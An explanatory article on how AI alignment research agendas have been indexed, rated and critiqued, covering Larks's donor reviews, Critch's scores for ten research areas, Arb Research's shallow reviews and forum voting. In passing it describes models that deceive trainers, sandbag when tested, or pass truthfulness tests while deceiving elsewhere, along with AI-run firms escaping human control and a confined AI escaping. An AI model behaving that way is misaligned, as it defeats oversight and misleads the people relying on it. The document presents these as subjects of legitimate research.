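# Published reviews and critiques of AI alignment research agendas

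## What is a research agenda, and who publishes reviews of them?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems, especially very capable future ones, act in line with human intentions and values. The people who work on it in companies, universities and non-profits disagree about which approaches could succeed and even about what the problem is. Since about 2016, some of them, along with interested outsiders, have published reviews of the field's research. These include lists of who is doing what, ratings of whole research areas, essays arguing that nearly everyone is avoiding the difficult part, and critiques of individual groups. Most appeared on web forums rather than in journals.

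Reviewers use "alignment" loosely, often interchangeably with "AI safety". Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) defines AI safety as technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects. This includes work on making systems follow instructions, giving them good values and restraining their abilities, but excludes policy and deliberate misuse. An earlier edition of the same yearly list, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), by Gavin Leech and colleagues, came with a complaint that "alignment" is confusing and attracts money and goodwill, and therefore people who misuse the word. In 2026, a commenter on *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon*, the announcement of a planned academic journal, wrote that much of the theoretical work called alignment has nothing directly to do with giving an AI human values.

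### Agendas and theories of change

A research agenda is a line of work that shares methods, aims or people, often across several papers and organisations. Arb Research groups work into an agenda based on similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Agendas grouped this way vary widely in how organised they are. The Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic is a tightly organised effort to reverse-engineer neural networks. The ordinary training on feedback that most laboratories do, by contrast, has no leader, and its practitioners may not think of themselves as having an agenda.

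Agendas are awkward units to count and compare. A paper by Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, appears under three separate agendas in the 2025 list, so adding up the papers per agenda would count it three times. The boundaries also change from year to year. In 2023 Leech and colleagues described ordinary training on feedback as "not really an agenda, but part of agendas"; two years later it had its own section and an estimated workforce of more than 500 full-time equivalents (FTEs, a count of people that adjusts for part-time work). *Appendices to the live agendas* (2023) placed debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides, in the "graveyard", the reviewers' name for agendas they believe inactive, and noted that it now went by another name. In 2025 it was listed as active again under its old name. Whether a critic was right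 to call debate dead in 2023 therefore depends on whether "agenda" refers to the name or the work.

Each agenda comes with a theory of change, the chain of steps by which the research is supposed to make advanced AI safer. For example, unlearning is the attempt to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. Its theory of change has three steps: a model picks up dangerous knowledge, for instance of virology; developers erase that knowledge, which costs much less than training a new model from scratch; and the model they release is safer as a result. A critic can accept the first and last steps and still reject the argument. The work that Arb Research cites against unlearning includes a paper arguing that existing evaluations of it are inconclusive, and if nobody can tell whether the knowledge is gone, the second step is in doubt.

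Theories of change also rest on assumptions about how hard alignment is. Arb Research calls the assumed difficulty the target case, following a classification by the researcher Richard Ngo. In the optimistic case, dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment, and a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. In the worst case, models seek power and deceive their trainers from the start. The pessimistic case lies between these two. Much of the disagreement between reviewers comes from these assumptions, since a method designed for the optimistic case can look worthless to someone who expects the worst case.

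### The main families of work

Iterative alignment, which older texts call prosaic alignment, means improving a model's behaviour by repeatedly training it on feedback about its outputs. Most companies that build large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, do this. One assumption of the approach is that a model will find it hard to deceive its trainers at the first attempt.

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that humans cannot easily check themselves. Debate is one such method. Its supporters hope that a true claim is easier to defend convincingly than a false one, which would let a human judge get reliable answers from systems the judge does not trust.

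Interpretability researchers look inside a model instead of at its outputs. In the most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, they try to reverse-engineer a network into the algorithms it has learned. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret.

Evaluations, or evals, test what a model can do and what it tends to do. Some measure how long a task it can complete unaided, and others check for signs that it hides its abilities when it detects a test. Agent foundations, which is much further from present-day systems, consists of mathematical and philosophical work on agency, decision and abstraction. Its supporters expect to need this work to align AI systems far more capable than any that exist. The families also differ in size. Arb Research estimates that more than 100 full-time equivalents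 work on capability evaluations, and between one and ten on "tiling agents". This theoretical agenda, close to agent foundations, is about AI systems that modify themselves without losing their goals.

### Four kinds of review

An index is a review that lists existing agendas. In their 2023 list, Leech and colleagues tried to give a summary, some names, recent outputs, funders, an estimated headcount and known critiques for each agenda they could find. They justified the list by arguing that nobody can improve an allocation of resources without knowing the current one. An index still requires judgment about what counts as an agenda and which critiques to link, and they conceded that "even a linkdump is plenty subjective".

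Leech and colleagues contrasted their list with the yearly reviews by Larks, a pseudonymous writer who aimed to direct donations. Those reviews are ratings, meaning judgments of what is worth doing or funding. Rating requires a standard of value as well as information, so two raters who agree on every fact can still rank the same agendas in opposite orders if their standards differ.

A general pessimistic assessment is a review of whether any work in the field addresses the hard part of the problem. The best-known example is a 2022 essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. Soares discussed a range of proposals to explain why he thought the field neglected what he calls the sharp left turn, his hypothesis that an AI's abilities will at some point generalise widely while its alignment does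 not. A review of this kind is sound only if its author has identified the hard part correctly.

Other reviewers examine whether a single organisation or agenda does what its supporters claim. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie did this for interpretability in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), and anonymous critics writing as Omega examined whole organisations. A narrow critique can cover staffing, budgets and particular experiments, which gives later readers more to check.

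Many texts mix these kinds. Leech and colleagues, for example, prefaced their index with opinions, including that the big laboratories were "betting the farm on scalable oversight". A reader who takes an index for a neutral record can miss such opinions.

### Forums as informal referees

Most of these reviews appeared on three connected sites. LessWrong is a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018 and still runs, specializes in alignment research. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), about 50 to 100 members could post there without prior approval, and any of them could promote a LessWrong post to it. The founders reasoned that a young field would gain more from immediate publication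 and "distributed rating of quality" than from journals.

Readers rate posts and comments by voting them up or down. The points an author receives add up to their "karma", and an author's own votes count for more as their karma grows. According to a LessWrong help page by jimrandomh and others, a strong vote counts for one point from a newcomer, six from a user with 1,000 karma, and sixteen, the maximum, from a user with 500,000. The EA Forum weights votes in a similar way. Howard (2025), in *Poll*, objected that this encourages groupthink, because people who hold the dominant views collect more karma and so have more power to reward posts that share those views. This concern applies directly to agenda reviews, because the voters often work on the agendas under review or fund them.

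Commenters do some of a referee's work, but only after publication. Under the 2023 appendices, a researcher objected that the text credited him with work he had never done, and the author thanked him and promised a proper entry. Such corrections depend on the right person happening to read the post. In *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies* (2026), the founders of the planned alignment journal call forum feedback "extremely uneven and illegible" and say that deep expert review is often lacking for all but the most popular work. To address this, they plan to pay reviewers and publish their names, according to the announcement.

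Some prominent researchers doubt that more reviewing would help. In *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review* (2023), the LessWrong team asked alignment researchers to judge old posts. Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind replied that reviewers would have to be more competent than the authors, and that they would mostly repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing. Another commenter answered that a reviewer need only make different mistakes from the author. Shah agreed but still predicted that reviewers would not catch the problems. He also said that he gave private feedback to authors whose work he rated highly, because writing it for the public would take perhaps ten times the effort. Some of the best-informed criticism is therefore missing from the public record.

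### LessWrong's annual review

Votes on a new post measure first impressions. To correct for this, LessWrong has held an annual review since 2019, in which users reassess posts that are one to two years old. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023) asks, among other things, whether a post turned out to be valuable and whether it withstood further scrutiny. The EA Forum later copied the format for a review of its first decade.

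The process has three stages. Users first nominate posts with preliminary votes, and a post needs two positive votes to advance. For the next month, people discuss and review the nominated posts, and any post with at least one review can enter the final vote. In the final vote, each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, which fits the formula *n*(*n*+1)/2, where *n* is the vote's strength. In the most recent round, for posts from 2024, users nominated 671 of 4,826 posts, 196 of those received a review and a positive vote total, and 363 people voted, according to RobertM's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026).

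Agenda reviews have done fairly well under this system, which puts the top 50 posts of each year into a permanent "Best of LessWrong" collection. In Ben Pace's *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024), Soares's essay came 14th and an index from the same year, *What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, came 56th. In Raemon's *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025), Segerie's critique of interpretability came 26th and the 2023 shallow review came 46th.

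These ranks show that readers still valued a text after a year or two, but they are weak evidence that its claims were true. The electorate is small and tilted towards established users. In the 2022 round, 121 of the 333 voters had at least 1,000 karma, and they cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes. The rules also discourage some criticism, because whoever writes the first review of a bad post qualifies it for the final vote. A commenter pointed this out on the December 2025 announcement of the review, in which RobertM of the LessWrong team had asked *Are we full of bullshit?* Another commenter wanted an "anti-review" to look for popular posts that proved false, since the existing process makes no attempt to falsify anything. The team partly addresses these concerns by displaying well-received critical reviews beside winning posts.

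RobertM conceded that most questions on LessWrong do not allow a decisive experiment, and that even where machine-learning experiments are easy to run, it is unclear how much they reveal about the dangers that motivated them.

### When has a judgment aged well?

Finding out whether a reviewer was right therefore takes more than a vote. It mainly depends on whether events so far could have contradicted the claim, whether the predicted thing happened, and whether it happened for the reason the reviewer gave.

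Many claims cannot yet be checked. "No laboratory will use this method by 2025" can be, but nobody can test "This method will fail on AI systems far beyond human ability" without such a system to try it on. Until then, the second claim should be treated as open, however well or badly the agenda has done in the meantime.

The third question is the easiest to skip. In an invented example, a critic writes in 2022 that a small group building lie detectors for language models will close within two years because its detectors will stop working on larger models. The group closes in 2024, and people say the critic was right. But it closed because its only donor ran out of money, and a year later another team got the same detectors to work on much larger models. The critic's claim was checkable and the prediction came true, but the reason was false. A donor who concluded that lie detectors stop working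 on larger models would have refused to fund something that worked. If the detectors had instead failed on larger models while the group survived by moving to a different problem, the critic would have been right about the detectors despite wrongly predicting that the group would close.

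## How did reviewers rate agendas, and how do the ratings look now?

A donor, or a student choosing a thesis topic, wants to know which work is better, and an index does not show that. Larks, the pseudonymous reviewer mentioned above, compared organisations every year from 2016 to 2021 to help donors decide. In 2020 the researcher Andrew Critch scored ten areas of work to help researchers do the same. They reached nearly opposite conclusions about some of the same research.

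### A yearly comparison for donors

Larks modelled the series on the work of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and of securities analysts. The basic idea was to compare what each organisation had produced in a year with what it had spent. Larks shared drafts with six organisations for the first edition and 22 for the last.

Larks relied mostly on papers as evidence, and largely ignored conferences and public outreach because an outsider cannot easily tell who deserves credit for, say, growing public interest in AI risk. When several organisations had worked on a paper, Larks gave most of the credit to the first author's organisation. The review covered December to November so that it could appear in time for end-of-year giving.

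Because AI safety has no unit like the years of life GiveWell counts or the profits an analyst counts, Larks asked how much a paper added to the understanding of a problem, and whether someone with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. The second criterion, replaceability, favoured abstract mathematics over work on problems that companies had their own reasons to solve. Larks also preferred technical papers to essays on strategy. A participant in the discussion under *Reflections on Larks 2020 AI alignment literature review*, an essay about the 2020 edition, similarly said that most strategy papers had taught them little, though a few early ones had been extremely useful.

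Reviewers applied these criteria to *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper from MIRI. The paper describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The method treats the statements as securities in a market and requires prices that no trader can exploit very much. Larks thought the paper very impressive, counted it among the most valuable of the year and gave MIRI the largest share of that year's donations. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, then awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because one of its reviewers admired the same paper. This agreement is some evidence that the mathematics was good, but much weaker evidence that the result would make any AI system safer.

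Larks also estimated how urgently each organisation needed money by dividing its cash and promised grants by its planned budget for the next year. In the 2021 edition, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university group in Berkeley, had about $11 million and planned to spend $1.75 million, so it had enough for roughly six years. AI Impacts, a small group that studies how AI might develop, had enough for about half a year. Larks was sceptical of any charity that asked for money when it had much more than 18 months of reserves. Larks's donations therefore shouldn't be read as a ranking of research quality, since an organisation could do excellent research and still be a poor place to donate.

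Larks was open about most of his method's weaknesses. He generally did not check the proofs in papers, and sometimes wrote that he had not followed the mathematics. Apart from a few questions sent by email, he relied on public information, which he thought would make him less biased than insiders, who tend to favour people they know. But he became less independent over time. In 2016 he criticised Open Philanthropy's evaluation of MIRI because of the personal ties it disclosed, such as evaluators sharing a house with people connected to MIRI. Five years later he had so many conflicts of interest, some of which he could not disclose, that he told readers to assume one for every organisation in the review.

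### Organisations that disclosed little

A reviewer who judges published output must decide how to treat organisations that publish little. In 2016 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had no research on its website, several years after its founding. Larks encouraged it to post work before peer review so that donors could consider it. The next year the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford asked Larks to leave it out. He complied by giving no opinion on whether to fund it, although he praised two of its papers and said it would otherwise have been a strong candidate.

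Secret research was harder to handle. Larks accepted that researchers should keep safety work to themselves if it could also help people build more dangerous systems. But donors who fund secret work may be funding someone who is doing nothing, and if they refuse to fund it, researchers have a financial reason to publish findings they should withhold. Larks never found a general solution. In practice he gave little credit for work he could not see, and in 2019, after years of donating to MIRI, he stopped because it disclosed too little.

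In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017, much of it unpublished, had been disappointing and that it was winding the programme down. Larks's decision looks good in hindsight, but he had not predicted the failure. He had only declined to assume success, and he would have treated a successful secret programme the same way. The episode supports his rule as a precaution for donors, but it isn't evidence that he could tell good secret research from bad.

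FHI is a clearer example of how missing information can hide an organization's problems. In the 2021 edition, Larks reported that the university had barred FHI from fundraising and that FHI could not share its finances. He did not know why. FHI apparently had enough money to last until the ban ended, which people expected in the new year. It closed in April 2024, after years of difficulty with its host faculty. Larks did not predict the closure, but he warned that the lack of disclosure made it very difficult to evaluate FHI as a place to donate. Its papers alone, which he had consistently rated highly, gave no reason to expect trouble.

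### Coded conclusions and unspoken criticism

Larks wanted readers to consider the evidence and reach their own conclusions before they saw his, so he encoded his final donation decisions in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Free tools can decode it in seconds. *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, told donors to search the review for "conclusions" and decode the text there. For donors who didn't want to do that, the post linked directly to the donation page of Larks's top choice.

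The decoded decisions show how his preferences changed. In 2016 he gave somewhat more to MIRI than to FHI, and a smaller amount to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which had a very small budget. In 2017 most of the money went to MIRI and GCRI. By 2019 he was giving to CHAI, GCRI, Ought and the Long-Term Future Fund. Ought studied how to break hard questions into parts that people can check, and the fund makes small grants to individuals and projects. In 2021 he chose only the fund, explaining that many of the groups with the best research were companies, already had enough money or disclosed too little.

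Larks's reviews are better evidence of what he admired than of what he rejected. He thought that the field was producing a considerable amount of poor work and that peer review was failing to stop it. He also doubted that the convention of quietly ignoring such work was safe, because he had several times learned only by chance that people he respected thought a paper he admired was very bad. But he disliked conflict and mostly followed the convention himself. When he omitted a paper, readers could not tell whether he had run out of time, had never heard of it or thought it worthless.

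In the last edition, Larks tried to add other people's judgment to his own by asking each organisation which other organisation it would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund won easily, and the general suggestion to fund something that seemed neglected came a distant second. He considered the result significant, but recognised that such a poll favours well-known organisations and that some respondents may have hoped for grants from the winner. Some organisations were unwilling to answer, and he regretted not having promised to publish only combined results. The poll drew on more inside knowledge than one reviewer could have, but it mainly measured confidence in a group of grantmakers and gave almost no information about which research agendas the respondents thought would work.

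### Which of Larks's judgments can be checked?

Few of the ratings in the series are predictions, but some of Larks's reasons for them are. In 2016 he was more confident in the usefulness of FHI's research than in that of MIRI's. He thought it quite likely that researchers would reach general AI by a route that made MIRI's plan unworkable, such as simply adding more layers to neural networks. The most capable AI systems today are very large neural networks, so he was right about the direction of the technology. This doesn't settle whether MIRI's kind of theory is useless, because some of its supporters expect to need it only for more capable systems.

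In 2018, Larks reviewed the original proposal for debate between AI systems. He called the paper excellent and reasoned that honesty should be the best strategy as long as it is easier to refute a lie than to tell one. Three years later he reviewed a report by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano on what they called obfuscated arguments, which a debater can know to be wrong without being able to find the step that fails. This leaves the honest side with nothing decisive to show the judge. Larks noted that such arguments had always been possible in theory, and that the new information was how commonly they could arise.

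This finding weakened the condition that Larks's praise depended on, but Arb Research still listed the agenda as active in 2025. His review was more useful than the word "excellent" alone would suggest, because it identified the assumption that most needed testing.

Larks also expected very small groups to have trouble growing, because their founders often work for little pay and have few people to coordinate, and these advantages disappear as an organisation expands. AI Impacts spent about $90,000 in 2018 and planned to spend about $360,000 in 2019. Its spending peaked at $316,000 that year and then fell, and for most of 2021 it had only one or two people. GCRI planned to grow in 2019, but Larks found that it produced less than before. Both cases fit his expectation, but they are only two cases, and he did not establish that growth caused the decline in either.

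### The end of the series and what followed

Larks (2022) announced in *Larks's Quick takes* on 30 August that he would not write a seventh review, because the reviews took a great deal of time, he had too many conflicts of interest, and he no longer needed the project to stay involved in the community. He also argued that the reviews were now of little use to small donors, because large funders such as Open Philanthropy and FTX, a cryptocurrency company with a large philanthropic programme, had taken over much of the field's funding.

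Larks divided a small donor's options into three cases. If a large funder already supports an organisation, a small gift mostly replaces money the funder would have given anyway. If large funders have considered and rejected an organisation, a small donor who disagrees with them is probably wrong. If they have never heard of it, Larks probably had not either. One commenter replied that the review could now do more good by changing the minds of large funders. Another thought the total benefit might be higher than ever, since people were making more decisions about more activity, though Larks's time had also become more valuable.

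He described the change in funding accurately. In 2016 none of the organisations he consulted had told him that they did not want more donations, but by 2021 several, including MIRI, were not actively seeking any. But the first case depended on the large funders staying in business, and FTX collapsed in November 2022, less than three months after the announcement, so an organisation that had seemed certain of support could need small donors again. The collapse does not refute the rest of the argument or affect his other reasons for stopping.

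The influence of the six reviews is difficult to measure. Larks later recalled that some donors had told him, occasionally years afterwards, that they had used the reviews, but they usually didn't say how much difference the reviews had made. The posts collected many forum votes, but so did posts that had taken far less effort. He considered the highlight to be a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, but did not know of anything Suleyman had done as a result.

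Later overviews were more descriptive. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, included a table of each group's problem, approach and size. According to the table, Team Shard had four to six people, had started in spring 2022 and was studying how an outer training process instils inner values in a system. Its approach was to look for patterns in the values that current training methods and human development produce, then turn those patterns into quantitative rules. Another row described about two full-time equivalents of work, begun around August 2019, on making an AI reliably refer to particular objects in the world by studying which concepts training tends to produce in very different systems.

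The table listed the problem and the approach separately, which made it easier to see where an approach might not solve its problem. For a project on truthful AI, with about ten people, the problem was deception and the approach was to create standards and datasets for measuring how truthful models are. Good scores on such a dataset would not be enough to solve deception, because a model could give true answers whenever it recognised a test and still deceive people elsewhere. The people described can correct facts such as group sizes and starting dates, but a group's purpose is more open to interpretation, as the words "my understanding of" in the title indicate.

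The 2023 shallow review differed even more from Larks's reviews because it was not mainly meant to direct donations and deliberately left out judgments of the work's quality.

### Critch's scores for ten research areas

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch rated areas of research but refused to rate individual people or institutions, because he wanted to be free to make negative comments. The scores drew on two years of work on a longer report about research that might prevent human extinction. Critch called them "entirely subjective" and said he had deliberately not deferred to other researchers' views. LessWrong later included the essay in its "Best of" collection for 2020.

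Critch used "existential safety" to mean preventing AI from posing risks to humanity that are morally comparable to extinction or worse. He scored each area from 0 to 10 on three scales. Helpfulness measures how much contributions to the area are likely to reduce such risks, given that anyone can use published research, including people who don't care about safety. Educational value measures how much a researcher who does care would learn by studying the area. Neglect compares the area's technical progress so far with the progress Critch thought necessary. He estimated neglect for 2015 and 2020 and forecast it for 2030.

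| Area | What researchers study | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping systems reliable when conditions change | 1 | 4 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Agent foundations | Basic theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI systems that interact | 2 | 6 | 5, 4, 0 |
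| Preference learning | Learning what people want in a form that can guide AI | 1 | 4 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unintended effects while doing a task | 4 | 4 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Interpretability | Making AI reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 8, 6, 2 |
| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair | 6 | 5 | 7, 3, 2 |
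| Computational social choice | Algorithms for making group decisions | 7 | 7 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 | 3 | 8, 7, 5 |

The areas near the top of the table need little or no social context, while those at the bottom involve many people and sometimes many AI systems. The helpfulness scores mostly rise from top to bottom. Critch thought most alignment research concerned a single person and a single AI system, whereas the hardest risks to resolve would come from interactions among many people, institutions and systems. Even if every system obeyed its owner, their combined actions could still cause a disaster that no owner wanted.

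He therefore gave credit to research that prepares for what he called governance demands, meaning social and political pressure on companies to make their technology meet some standard. If researchers find the necessary methods early, companies can less easily dismiss such a demand as impossible, and governments can more easily insist on it. This is why fairness research, which many alignment researchers would not count as part of their field, received a 6. It addressed an existing demand and gave computer scientists practice in turning a value that matters to a whole society into something a machine can use.

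Critch rated helpfulness and educational value separately, and agent foundations shows why. He gave it the highest educational score, partly because it examines the basic operations from which a society of AI systems would be built, such as a person delegating a task or one system upgrading another. Suppose such an operation happens a million times and any one failure would be catastrophic. The chance that all of them go well is the product of the individual chances, so for it to reach just 55%, the average chance *p* for each must satisfy *p*^1,000,000 = 0.55, which gives *p* ≈ 0.9999994. Rough ideas about what an agent is and how it decides are unlikely to justify that much confidence. But a better theory of agents could also help advertisers manipulate people or developers build powerful systems with bad aims, so Critch gave the area only a 3 for helpfulness.

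The scores are less precise than they look. Critch admitted that human-robot interaction was especially hard to score for neglect. He gave it 5, 4 and 3 because he wanted nearly the whole field of AI to move towards it, but said he would have chosen 4, 3 and 2 for readers who just wanted a small field where they could have a large influence. He also gave no formula for combining the three scales. Interpretability and accountability have the same helpfulness score, but he expected interpretability to become much less neglected by 2030. A student in 2020 who wanted to work where few others would be might therefore have chosen accountability, despite its low educational value, while one who wanted to learn from an established body of work would have done better with interpretability.

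### Preference learning, from score to present state

Preference learning received one of the two lowest scores for helpfulness, although it is central to what most people call alignment. Critch expected companies to use it mainly to model customers well enough to sell them products and advertisements. He agreed that it would help make AI systems do what people want, but he did not think this would make humanity much safer. He thought more obedient systems would reach the market sooner and leave governments less time to agree on treaties. People could also use alignment methods to govern powerful AI systems built to make the world safer, but he objected that this amounted to trying "to take over the world in the name of making it safer".

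He compared his worry with an earlier one. In 2011, after reflecting on a talk by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, he had concluded that deep learning would take off and create an urgent need for alignment work. In 2020 he had a similar feeling about preference learning and alignment. He expected them to take off in the 2020s and 2030s and create a need for work on coexistence among many AI systems and people. He also expected alignment researchers to dismiss that work as premature.

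Preference learning took off quickly. OpenAI used human feedback to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and other companies followed. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people worked on iterative alignment, the broader family that includes this training. That fits Critch's forecast that the neglect of preference learning would fall from 1 to 0 by 2030. He was also right that commercial incentives would drive the growth, but he had emphasised consumer modelling and advertising, and the product that mattered most was the chatbot.

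The headcount does not fully show whether the forecast was right, because Critch defined neglect by technical progress relative to need and warned that this was different from popularity. Five hundred people could work on feedback and still leave its main problems unsolved. Someone who thinks the method will fail on much more capable systems could therefore reasonably call the area neglected today.

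The score of 1 for helpfulness is even harder to check. As his argument predicted, training on feedback made AI systems more useful and helped companies release them to the public quickly. But the score remains a matter of judgment, because whether the research increased or reduced the risk of extinction depends on what would have happened without it. Companies might have released capable systems later, or at about the same time but with less control over what the systems did.

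Larks and Critch rated the same research very differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, was possibly Larks's favourite paper of its year. In its experiments, people compared examples of an AI system's behaviour, and their choices trained a second model that guided the first. Larks welcomed this as a promising way to bring safety into mainstream machine learning. Critch listed the paper as a leading example of preference learning, but valued it for what readers could learn from it. Neither disputed that the method worked. Larks gave credit for progress on making a system do what people want, while Critch gave almost none because he expected the danger to come from other sources.

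Larks and Critch disagreed about fairness and policy for related reasons. Larks regarded most concern about algorithmic bias as political, although he saw some connection to the problem of learning human values. He also feared that campaigning directly for regulation would turn AI researchers against safety, and he thought progress depended mainly on persuading them. Critch wanted researchers to prepare for regulation by showing in advance that its demands were achievable.

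In the 2021 edition, Larks challenged the idea that competition among AI systems would be the main danger. Critch had published scenarios in which companies run by obedient AI systems become extremely successful, slip out of human control and eventually cause human extinction. Larks replied that, according to standard economics, strong competition is good for customers, and that companies with thin profit margins could not afford to fortify themselves against humanity or make enemies of their customers. The best version of the argument he could construct was that companies would exploit weak property rights, as polluters do, and the remedy for that might look like a carbon tax.

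This is probably the most important disagreement behind the two sets of ratings. If Larks is right, systems that obey their owners and compete within good laws should mostly produce good results, and Critch's low score for preference learning is much less justified. If companies could become powerful enough to escape both the law and their customers, the textbook model of competition would no longer apply, and work on accountability would deserve its 8. The disagreement has not been resolved since 2021, because no economy yet runs mainly on AI systems.

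### Agent foundations and interpretability since 2020

Critch forecast that agent foundations would remain the most neglected of the ten areas, with its neglect score falling only from 8 to 7 by 2030. He estimated that about half of the world's progress in it came from MIRI and did not expect universities to do much more. The available evidence fits his forecast but is thin. For example, Arb Research estimated that at most ten people worked on tiling agents, but that is only a small part of the area, and headcount is a poor measure of progress.

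He expected one of the largest changes for interpretability, from 6 in 2020 to 2 in 2030. He thought companies would invest in it because developers need to understand their systems to improve them, and he warned that he might lose enthusiasm if commercial or military aims came to dominate. Companies have begun to invest, including Anthropic, which was founded the year after he wrote and runs the organised Circuits work described earlier. Researchers now have tools such as sparse autoencoders.

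Whether this is the progress Critch wanted depends on what "interpretability" means. He favoured a strict definition, which he associated with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Under that definition, a system is interpretable if its reasoning is already structured so that people can understand it without much further engineering. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually start with a network that nobody understands and try to work out what it does. Critch included some of this research among his examples, so the growth counts in part. But one of his main hopes was that companies and countries would be able to inspect each other's AI systems well enough to cooperate and sign treaties. A tool that helps a company's engineers find a fault does not give a rival or a government that ability, so by this standard the area could still be badly neglected in 2030 even if thousands of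 people work in it.

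## How is an annual shallow review made?

The shallow reviews aimed only to record what people were working on, whereas Larks and Critch each judged research by their own standard. Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the consultancy Arb Research, made the 2023 edition with a collaborator called Stag, and larger teams made the 2024 and 2025 editions. The reviewers call their work shallow because they are not specialists in most of what they list and spend little time on each entry, about an hour in 2024 and two hours in 2025.

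Two hours is enough to find an agenda's main papers and summarise its aims, but not to find out whether the research works. A commenter on the 2023 edition, who had written detailed opinions of other people's agendas about three times, estimated that it took roughly 100 hours each time just to explain the disagreement clearly. At that rate, the 2025 edition, with about 70 agendas, would have taken about 7,000 hours instead of 140.

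### Gathering the links

In 2023 Leech and colleagues included an agenda if Leech had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. Leech warned that the list was probably a couple of months behind because he didn't go to parties. One commenter complained that the list favoured projects familiar to LessWrong readers, and pointed to 16 academic projects that the US National Science Foundation had funded. Leech replied that only one of the researchers seemed to be doing work relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The next year's review gave the foundation's programme its own entry.

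*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) started from the previous list and added a wider search. The reviewers used software to collect papers from machine-learning conferences and the preprint server arXiv. They also collected every Alignment Forum post and reviewed the top 100 by karma and novelty. They still made the final decision on what to include by "vibes", meaning whether an item seemed relevant to them. Leech later reported that the conference search had found some academic work that LessWrong underrated, though less than he had hoped.

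The 2025 search was much larger. Arb Research collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" (some academics' term for alignment) in its title or abstract. The team added all papers by about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, LessWrong posts about AI, other people's link collections, and material they found in a year of reading Twitter.

The review team collected about 300 links by hand, then built software to help with the rest. A language model filtered the candidate links for relevance and assigned them to agendas, but it systematically missed things. The team therefore made the filter cautious about rejecting links, then manually checked everything it kept and reclassified papers. They say they gave the model only one simple task at a time and watched the results closely, but at least one entry was published with invented titles.

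Arb Research's figures for this process don't quite agree. The finished review has about 800 links according to its introduction and about 700 according to its methods section. The text gives the size of the initial collection as more than 2,000, more than 3,000 and 3,300 in different places. The difference between 700 and 800 may come from links the team added by hand after filtering, but this is a guess.

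### Sorting the field

Leech and colleagues divided the 2023 list into four parts: understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve alignment, and theory. Leech told readers they probably wouldn't like the division. In 2024 the team kept most of this structure but noticed that much of the most interesting work was under "miscellaneous". They took this as a sign that their categories were wrong, or that a tree of categories was the wrong format.

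In 2025 the team replaced the split between understanding and control with one between black-box and white-box work. Black-box researchers study and shape how a model behaves, mostly without looking inside it, while white-box researchers examine its internal workings. The team also added a top-level category for evaluations, which had become numerous enough to warrant one, and another for research that starts from many interacting AI systems, which Critch had wanted more of in 2020.

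Another change in 2025 was to name agendas after a type of solution instead of a group or its leader. Research on how structure forms inside a model during training was listed under Timaeus, a research group, in 2023 and 2024, and under "Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability" in 2025. Arb Research called the new list "less charisma-based". Readers can now compare methods more easily, and headings don't become obsolete when a group closes or changes direction, but finding out what one small group does takes more searching.

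The team tried having an AI system build the categories from the papers, but the results were poor, so they drafted a taxonomy and divided the agendas among themselves, merging and splitting agendas as they worked. The resulting entries vary widely in size. The 2025 entry for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to see how it misbehaves, lists 57 outputs. The entry for "Scientist AI", a proposal to build powerful AI that models the world without pursuing goals in it, lists two. Because the team redraws the boundaries each year, an increase in the number of an area's agendas doesn't necessarily mean that more people work there.

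### One entry in three editions

Each entry follows a template, which the team changed in both 2024 and 2025. The table below condenses the red-teaming entry from each of the three editions.

| Field | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Attack current models, or make them misbehave on purpose, to test theories and methods | Same | Same |
| Theory of change | None given | None given | Varied attacks reveal weaknesses before anyone exploits them, which helps developers build better defences |
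| See also | Experiments that create misaligned models, threat modelling and others | Mostly the same | Other evaluations |
| Problems it could help with | Not in template | A confined AI escaping; goals that generalise wrongly | Same |
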